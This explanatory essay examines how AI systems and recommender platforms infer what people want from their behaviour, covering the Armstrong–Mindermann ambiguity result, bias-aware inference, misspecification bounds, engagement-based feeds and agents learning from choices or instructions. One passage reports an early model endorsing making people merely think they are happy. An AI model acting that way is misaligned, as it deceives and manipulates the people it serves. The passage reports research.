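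Favouring the simplest explanation can't distinguish a goal from its opposite either. If a sensible pair (p, R) fits the dieter's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which he wants the reverse and his planner acts on the opposite of what he wants. The second pair is almost as simple, because its description is only two minus signs longer. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is a single character.

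Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair would be longer than the degenerate ones, because it contains a detailed record of a person's mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair for those people would have to specify to what extent each price was a mistake. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because they treat either all of a person's acts as mistakes or none of them.

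This conjecture is open to doubt. If the brain contains something like goals and a faulty planner, the shortest program that produces a person's behaviour might use them. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because they contain that program plus some extra instructions. Physics also allows degenerate theories, such as a single law that everything happens exactly as it does, yet physicists still rely on simplicity to find better laws.

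That objection to the conjecture is fair, but it doesn't make the method work. The sensible pair would be shorter by only a few bits, and the choice of programming language could reverse a difference that small. The shortest program for a human brain may also have hundreds of interacting parts, with nothing to mark which are goals an assistant should serve and which are faults it should correct.

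Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the pair in which the person wants nothing, because that pair runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still treat the dieter as wanting nothing on weekdays and, at weekends, wanting exactly what he does.

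### Where normative assumptions could come from

A normative assumption rules out pairs of goals and ways of choosing that behaviour can't rule out. For example, the assumption that people do not reliably do the opposite of what they want rules out the contrary man. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for such assumptions to David Hume's argument that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is" without an extra premise.

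One source is speech. The dieter says he wants to lose weight, which favours the interpretation that he seeks health. But speech is also behaviour, so a complete policy already includes it. His words are evidence of what he wants only if the observer assumes that he usually knows his aims and reports them honestly.

Regret can also be evidence of what a person wants. If the dieter is miserable after eating cake, an observer could count the cake as a mistake. Regret is harder to fake than a statement, at least in private, and it is a response to a particular act. But it can mislead, because someone may feel guilty about cake only because his family has always mocked his weight, and a workaholic may regret every holiday.

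A third possibility is to use people's shared judgements of one another. People constantly decide that a friend has made a mistake or didn't mean to do what she did, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

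An observer might also examine the person's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, and she stays in even though Bob has been betting very confidently. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same act, but an observer who could see whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner would know which goal she had.

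If Alice were a computer program with clearly named variables, that would be easy. With a human brain, an observer would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, which would require further assumptions.

### Assuming that people are noisily rational

The usual premise in working systems, that people choose what is best for them apart from random slips, has a precise form known as the noisily rational or Boltzmann planner:

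probability of an act ∝ e^(β × value of the act)

A high β means that the person rarely makes mistakes. If the dieter eats the cake on 95 occasions out of 100, a program using this rule estimates that eating it is better for him than leaving it by ln(95/5)/β, or about 2.9/β. The calculation doesn't allow for weak will, so eating cake more often can only raise the estimate of how much he prefers it.

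Mathematicians can say quite exactly what behaviour reveals if they assume how a person turns goals into actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that if an agent is noisily rational and the observer knows its surroundings and discount rate, behaviour determines its reward function except for "potential shaping", which adds credits for entering a situation and cancels them with debits for leaving it. These additions never change which policy is better for that agent, but they can matter if the surroundings change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites a 2022 proof that observing people in sufficiently varied environments yields a reward function that works in new ones, even if some ambiguity remains.

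These guarantees are useful if the person really does choose this way, but the method gives no warning if they don't. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is noisily rational for some reward function. The method will therefore always return a reward function, which may not be the person's own.

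### Inferring biases and preferences together

A program could instead consider several possible planners and infer both which one a person has and what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built such a program in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. The people it observes may have false beliefs, and they may also discount hyperbolically, which means they divide the value of an outcome *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. A higher *k* means more impatience.

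Their example is someone walking through a small town with a donut shop and a vegetarian café. Each place gives one reward on eating and another shortly afterwards. Suppose the donut is worth 10 at first and −9 a step later, while the café meal is worth 2 and then 8. In total the café is much better, at 10 against 1. With *k* = 1, the walker compares them like this:

| | Donut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|
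| At home, 3 steps from the donut shop and 5 from the café | 10/4 − 9/5 = 0.7 | 2/6 + 8/7 ≈ 1.5 |
| At the donut shop door, 2 steps from the café | 10/1 − 9/2 = 5.5 | 2/3 + 8/4 ≈ 2.7 |

A walker sets out for a café but passes a donut shop on the way and ends up eating a donut. Evans and colleagues call her "naive" if she didn't foresee this. A "sophisticated" walker does foresee it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

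Suppose the program sees the walker make three trips. She eats donuts on two and takes the long route to the café on the other. A program that allowed only for random slips would conclude that she prefers donuts and took the long route by mistake. The program by Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that if she prefers donuts, each donut trip has a probability of 0.9 and the detour only 0.05, because it is a strange thing to do by accident. The three trips together then have a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.04. Suppose that if she prefers the café but is easily tempted, each donut trip has a probability of 0.5 and the detour 0.25, which gives 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06. If the two explanations started out equally likely, the probability that she prefers the café is now about 0.61, even though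 two of the three trips were for donuts.

Evans and colleagues compared their program with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The researchers describe this as agreement with the program, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. In another experiment, 120 people saw the walker go to the café twice and then get a donut, and they rated temptation as the best explanation for the last choice. People without this background more often suggested a plain preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer donut shop was open. People therefore seem to use temptation to explain behaviour mostly when they already have some idea of what the person wants.

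Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule out the program's inferences because the program considers only a short list of planners, none of which reverses or ignores a person's goals. The program also defines the walker's preferences as the total reward before discounting, so impatience always counts as a mistake. Someone who thinks pleasure now is worth more than comfort later would reject this premise, and observing more trips through the town could not prove them wrong. Models of impulsive clicking on websites depend on similar premises.

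Programmers can also let a program learn the planner from data instead of listing biases themselves. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this and found that learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the program had to use an approximate planner that it could adjust during learning, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, programs would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

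### When the model of a person is slightly wrong

No list of biases will be complete, so it matters how much error a missing one causes. Steinhardt and Evans give an example close to the novelist's situation. A woman has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last possible day. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort, and a program uses her behaviour each day to infer how much she values finishing.

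A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, because waiting gains her nothing. If someone still hasn't written it by the sixth day, a program that assumes people are rational apart from random slips assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finishes it on the ninth, the program attributes her behaviour mostly to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

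A program can misread other behaviour besides procrastination. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she likes walking. If she keeps resetting her passwords because she forgets them, a program that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that she enjoys resetting them.

A program can predict someone's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they want. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A program that assumes he loves boring tasks will predict his behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that identifies his goal correctly but makes small errors about his plans could easily score lower, in which case a developer choosing by accuracy would pick the wrong program.

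In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared the harm done by irrational behaviour with the harm done by misunderstanding it. Programs given a simulated person's bias could often infer the reward well, and some biases even improved the inference. Programs that wrongly assumed noisy rationality did much worse, and this loss was much larger than the differences between biases. One simulated person could see only four steps ahead, so he walked to a nearby reward without noticing one further away. The program assumed that he had seen both, and inferred that the distant one could not be much better.

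These were large errors about people, but Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very small errors can also be serious. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. If a program is even slightly wrong about the discount rate, or about how acts lead to outcomes, the reward function it infers is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

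Some arithmetic shows how so small a mistake can matter. Suppose an assistant assumes that the novelist values each day at 0.99 of the day before, when the true figure is 0.98. Take any reward function for her, and add 990 points for opening the video app and a loss of 1,000 points the next day. At the assumed rate, the additions cancel:

990 − (0.99 × 1,000) = 0

The assistant therefore expects the same behaviour with or without them, and cannot tell which reward function is hers. At her true rate, they don't cancel:

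990 − (0.98 × 1,000) = 10

Multiplying both additions by a hundred would raise the difference to 1,000. This matters in practice because researchers' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in recording what a person does can produce a reward function almost opposite to the true one. Someone who barely prefers cake to fruit acts almost exactly like someone who barely prefers fruit to cake, so a small error can make one look like the other. This counts as a huge mistake on their scale because the scale ignores how strong a preference is, but a person who hardly cares would lose little if an assistant got it wrong.

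Not every error is dangerous. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) showed that a program can be completely wrong about how often a noisily rational person makes mistakes and still rank their options correctly. The later theorems also describe worst cases. They prove that some reward functions lead to large errors, but they don't show how common those reward functions are among real people.

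Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too found that a tiny bias can cause a huge error, but only by designing the bias to affect exactly the acts that the program would observe. For more natural behaviour, they proved that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × error in the model of the person

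where *c* is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to reward. Improving the model then steadily lowers the limit on the error. The proof requires, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never leads a person who already prefers it to switch to another. This seems natural for ice cream flavours, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

Researchers tested the idea with ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The program's guesses improved as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic, and no small error in the model led to a terrible guess.

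This is encouraging, but the task was much easier than inferring a person's goals. The program had to find a single number, and Hong and colleagues assumed that the data were enough to identify it. They also already knew where the pad was, so they could build a realistic model of the players from how people fly toward a known place. To build such a model of the novelist, researchers would need to know what she was aiming for, which is what they are trying to find out.

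### People who learn, and options that adapt

It is harder to infer what people want while they are still learning how to get it, because a beginner's failures can easily look like a lack of interest. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that some methods can reliably infer the goals of people who improve in certain ways, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

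*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that someone who reinterprets bad outcomes as good ones, in line with what they already believe, may settle permanently on the worse option. To an observer, this would look like a steady preference. The paper also proves that if a person's interpretation of outcomes is distorted in a fixed way that doesn't depend on their beliefs, nobody can identify the distortion from a record of past actions alone. An observer would have to intervene, perhaps by changing what the person sees and watching how they respond. It is still an open question whether observation alone could reveal a distortion that does depend on beliefs.

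Choices are also harder to interpret when the options people see depend on their tastes, as when a video app selects clips to suit each viewer. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) proves that any record of choices then fits some population of consistent choosers, so no pattern of clicks could show that the viewers were inconsistent. The choices still carry some information about what people prefer, but much less than if the app had shown everyone clips at random.

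### The reply from prior knowledge

A natural reply is that real learners never start from every possible planner. When people see someone run towards a bus stop, they assume the runner wants to catch the bus, not miss it. An AI that has read millions of novels, diaries and letters should know just as well how people usually behave, and could start from that knowledge.

Armstrong and Mindermann would largely agree, since they saw their result as a reason to find a small set of good assumptions and infer the rest from data. Prior knowledge of people supplies such assumptions but doesn't remove the need for them. Writing a diary is also behaviour, and an AI that learns from diaries what counts as a lapse assumes that the writers judged their own lapses correctly.

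Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, says in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024) that a decade ago she worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it didn't know that people might care about it. Google's Gemini model now has that knowledge, but she worries that developers can't reliably turn it into a system's goal. When she asked a model whether it should make people merely think that they were happy, it answered no if she asked for an explanation and yes if she asked only for yes or no. That was an early model by today's standards, but a system can still know what people want without having it as a goal.

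Prior knowledge also helps more with some ambiguities than with others. An assistant can use it to rule out the contrary man, because no such person is known. It is less useful for telling the cake lover from the health seeker, because both are common and many cake lovers say they are on a diet. To tell them apart, the assistant needs evidence about this particular man.

The dieter could rate what the assistant does, but his ratings may have the same bias as his behaviour. Dragan gives the example of someone with an addiction who would ideally like to be rid of it but, in the moment, approves of an assistant that feeds it and dislikes one that tells him to stop. She recommends that AI systems stay uncertain about what people want. This protects them from reading too much into coincidences, but not from feedback that is wrong in the same direction every time. If the dieter gives his ratings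 with cake within reach, more ratings will only make the assistant surer that he wants cake.

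## Why do clicks and viewing time misstate what users want?

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products people see, are probably the largest use of revealed preference. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes the system Twitter used in April 2023. For each tweet, the algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply to it, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

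Accurate predictions of what people will watch can still be misleading about what they want. The novelist's video app can probably predict which clip will keep her watching at half past ten, but it has no data about her novel.

### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes a pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. Its manufacturer only wants happy customers who will recommend the pantry to their friends. At first, the milk never runs out and the owner discovers new foods. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and had coped by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because those bags disappear quickly, the pantry orders more of them, then larger ones, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

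The small bags were a compromise between two of the owner's aims, and the pantry undid that compromise, though nobody intended it to. Kleinberg and his co-authors use the term "inversion problem" for a task where the goal concerns a mental state, such as what someone wants, but the data record only behaviour, so somebody has to infer the mental state from the behaviour.

They compare inferring what people want from what they do to using sonar. A submarine crew times an echo and uses the speed of sound in water to calculate a distance. If the crew didn't know that speed, more echoes would not help. A longer record of the owner's snacks would likewise improve the pantry's predictions of what the owner will eat, but it would not show which snacks the owner was glad to have eaten. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in general terms that inferring wants from behavior requires an assumption about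 how wants lead to actions. For instance, the pantry's designers might assume that people choose food more wisely in a shop than with an open bag in front of them, and so give more weight to what the owner used to buy.

### Two selves in one session

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that users' regret over the time they spend on a platform can have a deeper cause than the company's greed for advertising money. Their model describes a platform whose owners want only to make users happy but judge happiness by engagement.

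In the model, a user views one item after another, and two selves share control. The considered self gains a value *v* from each item while it is interested. After each item it stays interested with probability *q*; otherwise it loses interest and gains nothing more. Viewing each item also means giving up *W*, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. The impulsive self ignores both values. With probability *p*, an item appeals to it, and the user goes straight on to the next one. The considered self can decide to leave only when an item does not appeal to the impulsive self.

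A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the user gains *v* − *W* from each. In the second, the considered self wants to leave but has to wait for an item that does not grip the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and the user loses *W* on each. Adding the two phases gives

average length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

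Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and the platform makes its content steadily harder to put down:

| Chance that an item grips the impulsive self (*p*) | Average items viewed | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 (a visit would average −9, so the user stays away) |

As *p* rises from 0 to 0.9, sessions nearly triple in length while the user loses nine-tenths of the benefit. Above about 0.91, a visit would do more harm than good, and the user in this model foresees that and stops coming. The platform's managers would see engagement climb for months and then lose the user without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform changes only *p*, sessions are longest at the value where a visit is worth nothing to the user.

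Better content also lengthens sessions. If nothing gripped the impulsive self, and the considered self stayed interested after each item with probability 13/14, sessions would again average 14 items, but the benefit would be 28 instead of 1. From session length alone, no one could tell these cases apart, not even a well-meaning outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed.

Platforms need not make everything less gripping, because what people find hard to stop watching is often also more enjoyable. Suppose *v* starts at 3 and rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to *p*. The benefit then rises from 10 to 11 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and only later falls, reaching 4.6 at 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a party host who keeps refilling the bowls, which does guests no harm if the bowls hold salad but may if they hold potato chips.

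The model assumes that the considered self's preferences are the ones that count. Someone who held the Cynic's theory that Alexander described could say that the impulsive self wants the videos and the considered self only likes to complain about them. The model also doesn't settle how to interpret the novelist's evenings. If the clips give her two hours of real rest, *q* is high and a long session is good for her. But her screen-time log would be the same if she stopped enjoying them at half past nine, which would mean that *p* is high.

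The model also does not show how often impulse takes over in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media for a while did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. That would be surprising if all their viewing time had reflected what they wanted.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues tested more directly whether engagement-based ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then went through the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

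The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, an angry feed may be their own doing. Any extra anger in the algorithm's selection needs another explanation. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the tweet expressed | +0.47 |
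| Anger the tweet expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

In the last two rows, people wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent ones, but across all tweets they slightly preferred its selection. So engagement carried a little information about what people wanted. The gain in satisfaction was very small, at 0.06 of a standard deviation, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

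Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets, using the ten the person had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that serves stated preferences may therefore reinforce what people already believe.

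This may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. The small pool of tweets may also partly explain the original result. People might welcome polite tweets from their opponents but have found few among the twenty, half of which the algorithm had picked. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit covered each person's feed at only one point in time, so it could not measure any lasting effect on their views.

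### Is behaviour more honest than a survey?

Platforms can reply that this trusts surveys too much. People can give a respectable answer without spending the time that viewing takes. One of the researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of almost four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix, and returned it unwatched four months later. A service that relied on such requests would send out many films that people didn't watch. Few users answer surveys, while everyone who opens an app produces data.

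*The Inversion Problem* grants that people's automatic responses are sometimes better than their deliberate ones in familiar settings, where they have had time to learn what works.

Platforms also prefer engagement because it makes them money. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, a 2026 University of Copenhagen press release about an experiment with other rankings, gives this as the reason platforms still rely on it. This profit motive does not show that the argument for using engagement is wrong.

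A study of Facebook found that in the United States, its main feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users, and posts by white friends lower for Black users. In India, the study found the same pattern between Hindu and Muslim users and their friends from the other group. Both patterns held after the researchers accounted for how interested users were in what each friend had posted. Yet when asked, users valued posts from both groups of friends about equally.

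Few people will tell a researcher that they would rather hear from friends of their own race. Someone who trusts clicks over surveys could therefore argue that users have this goal but conceal it or haven't noticed it, and that the feed has detected it.

Two other findings make that less likely. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends did not show the same pattern, and people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. In a laboratory experiment with a simple recommender system, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Since adding a friend is also behaviour, the disagreement is partly between quick and slow behaviour, and a platform that used only behaviour would still have to choose which kind to rely on. A Cynic could answer that people add friends with their reputation in mind, since others can often see the list.

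Slower judgment made the Facebook users more even-handed about race and religion, but the Twitter users favoured their own political side when they had time to think. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is partly a deliberate preference. If so, an assistant can't assume that someone would disown every bias it finds in their clicks.

### What young adults want from the news

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 engaged with in a news feed to what they said they wanted in one. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to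 reliable sources, but they had not engaged with them any more than with unreliable ones.

The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had it and excluded four who did not. The final sample was 20 people. Their test for the gap was also lenient, counting anyone who engaged with a low-quality kind of post and later gave that kind one coin or none. One coin for a single post is hardly a rejection, since an even split would give each post 1.25 coins.

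In the interviews, participants ranked 15 posts for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and explained their choices. They put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. Their feeds contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement-ranked feed. This is more encouraging than the Twitter result, but the researchers had deliberately chosen the 15 posts to include views from across the political spectrum. Participants were also choosing for someone else in front of an interviewer, and many people who would put a fact-checking article at the top of another person's feed would scroll past it in their own.

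Four of the 20 built something close to an engagement feed anyway. Two did so on purpose, because they thought a social media company would want users to stay. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable. The feeds those two built by hand misrepresented what they wanted, as their clicks would have.

People rarely click to impress a researcher, but a click records only what someone did at one moment with the options the platform had chosen. Surveys have the opposite weakness, because people answer them when they aren't tempted and may forget how strong the temptation is. Both kinds of evidence are useful, and some researchers have tried to combine them.

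### Separating enrichment from temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck give every item two values for each person: enrichment, which is what the person gains from it, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. In their model, people choose items by a weighted average of the two. When people rate an item afterwards, they give more weight to enrichment because they have more time to think.

Suppose the novelist gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 when she chooses and 0.75 when she rates:

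| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious documentary** | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| **Lively history show** | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| **Funny clips** | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

She would choose the clips and give the documentary the highest rating. If the platform knew both scores and both weights, it could solve for enrichment, which for the documentary is 1.5 × 6.5 − 0.5 × 3.5 = 8. In practice it would have to estimate the weights too, from many choices and ratings.

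Whether the platform should recommend the documentary depends on what she would do instead. Suppose her alternative one evening is another app, with an enrichment of 1 and a choice score of 5. If the platform offers only the documentary, she leaves for the other app and gains 1. If it offers the history show, she stays and gains 5. If it offers the clips as well as the history show, she picks the clips and gains 2, so an extra recommendation can leave her worse off.

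On another evening, her alternative is writing her novel, which has an enrichment of 9 and a choice score of 4. The platform should then recommend the documentary, because she will close the app and write instead of watching it. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knew all these values, and how likely each alternative was, would do best by always recommending the item that leads to the most expected enrichment, on or off the platform.

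In their simulations, this method beat rankings based on clicks, on ratings, on temptation alone and on enrichment alone. But the simulated people behaved as the model assumes, so this tested the calculations more than the psychology. A second test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. The data did not record which films people had turned down, so the researchers simulated those choices too. They also assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment.

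That assumption could easily fail. If people give five stars to films they think they ought to admire, the method will count respectable films as enriching, and the novelist will get documentaries she neither enjoys nor learns from. The method also requires a company to send its users elsewhere whenever that would be better for them. It works better for films and long videos, which people choose to watch, than for social media feeds, where people have usually read a post before they can decline it.

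### Return visits as evidence of benefit

Instead of relying on ratings, a platform could look at whether people come back. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the considered self decides whether to open the app, so a visit is better evidence of benefit than the length of a session. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues developed this idea at Meta in *System-2 Recommenders*.

They assume that every session makes another visit more likely, in two ways. The impulsive pull of a session is strong but fades quickly, while the effect of having gained something from it lasts longer. The rate of visits at time *t* is a base rate plus, for every earlier session, the sum

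*α*₁*β*₁e^(−*β*₁*s*) + *α*₂*β*₂e^(−*β*₂*s*)

where *s* is the time since that session, *α*₁ measures its impulsive pull, *α*₂ its benefit, and the *β*s set how fast each effect fades. In most of their experiments *β*₁ was 4 and *β*₂ was 1. After one unit of time, the impulsive effect had then dropped to about 2% of its initial strength and the beneficial one to 37%. If people who watched prank videos tend to return within the hour but not the next week, while people who watched cookery lessons keep returning, the program credits the lessons with more benefit.

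Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a program can separate impulse from benefit using only the timing of visits. The proof requires that the two effects fade at different rates and that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the person visited before. Real recommender systems constantly break the second condition because they adjust to each visit. The researchers tested the method only on data they generated from their model. In those tests, the method found the content with the most benefit, while ranking by engagement lost almost half the benefit even when impulse and benefit conflicted only slightly.

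The method has the most trouble with compulsive users, who most need it. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction, in which someone may keep returning whatever the experience was like. The novelist opens the app every night at nine. If she does it out of habit, or to avoid her manuscript, the program could still count her return as evidence that the videos do her good. It could also judge a service unhelpful when it solved someone's problem so well that they never needed it again.

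Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that people who benefit more from a platform tend to stay with it longer, and they expect that, across many users, return visits will be a better guide than engagement. That is plausible, but it gives an assistant much less reason to trust the pattern in any one person.

### Field experiments with other rankings

Researchers can also experiment with people's real feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked posts from participants' own feeds on X (formerly Twitter) according to values that mattered to them, such as caring. In one task, participants adjusted sliders for up to 19 values and then tried to pick out the feed that reflected a named value. They were right 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a single value, they were right 72.6% of the time.

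The new rankings were almost unrelated to X's own. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* reports an average of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This shows how little X's ranking reflected the values people chose, but not that they would be happier with the alternative, since someone can care deeply about tradition without wanting to see twenty posts about it.

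In a much larger and longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank posts on three platforms for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to one of five alternative rankings or to a control group. The alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, and the researchers report no loss of engagement. That weakens the claim that platforms can't afford to change their rankings. But these rankings were designed to produce outcomes that are good for society, which may differ from what each user would endorse.

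Feeds may also change what people want. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly gave X users either the algorithm's feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effects, so the influence may depend on the platform. Where a feed does have this influence, later surveys and clicks would partly measure the feed's effect.

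The most direct test would be to rank people's feeds by what they say they value and ask them months later whether they were glad of it. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a collaboration between outside researchers and Meta that is close to this test. Facebook users who volunteer get a feed that responds to their feedback over several months.

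## Does an AI learn more by asking people, watching them or helping them reflect?

A video app learns about its viewers mostly by watching them. An assistant that can hold a conversation can also ask the user what she wants, or help her think it through before she answers. Researchers have started to compare these methods, mostly on lotteries and social media feeds.

### Choices against written instructions

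Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their preferences to an AI agent better by making choices or by writing instructions. Their 267 subjects first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries, and could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices. For each subject, Ellis and Huang ran two agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, giving one the subject's 13 earlier choices and the other the instructions. Either agent's decisions could determine the subject's bonus, so subjects had a reason to take both tasks seriously.

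The agent given the choices correctly predicted 74% of the new choices, and the agent given the instructions predicted 71%. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance. An agent that knew nothing about the subject got 65% right, so the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions six. An agent given two choices did as well as the one given the instructions if those choices were difficult or came from a set designed to expose common inconsistencies. With two easy choices, where one lottery was clearly better, the agent got only 68% right.

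The main problem seems to have been how subjects wrote their instructions. When Claude wrote instructions from each subject's 13 choices, an agent that used them predicted 73%. So it was possible to put the information into words, but many subjects didn't manage it. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and the subjects' own averaged 239. Subjects used words like "highest" and "chance" much more often, while Claude used "expected" and "value" more. The main results were similar when Ellis and Huang used GPT-5.4, although GPT's instructions did no better than the subjects' own.

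The results also varied a lot between subjects. Choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Choices had the largest advantage among people who often broke the rules of expected utility theory. For example, someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but also prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides each probability in the first by four, so the theory implies that the person's preference should not change. Each inconsistency of this general kind was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent given instructions and 2.6 points for the agent given choices.

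Subjects could not tell which agent served them better. When they had to pick one to act for them, 56% picked the more accurate one, leaving out ties, which is not reliably better than chance. Most chose the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. An assistant may therefore gain little by letting its user decide whether it should rely on what she says or what she has done.

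Developers may already be making that decision. Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both kinds of information. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT 49%. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to how the two companies train their models.

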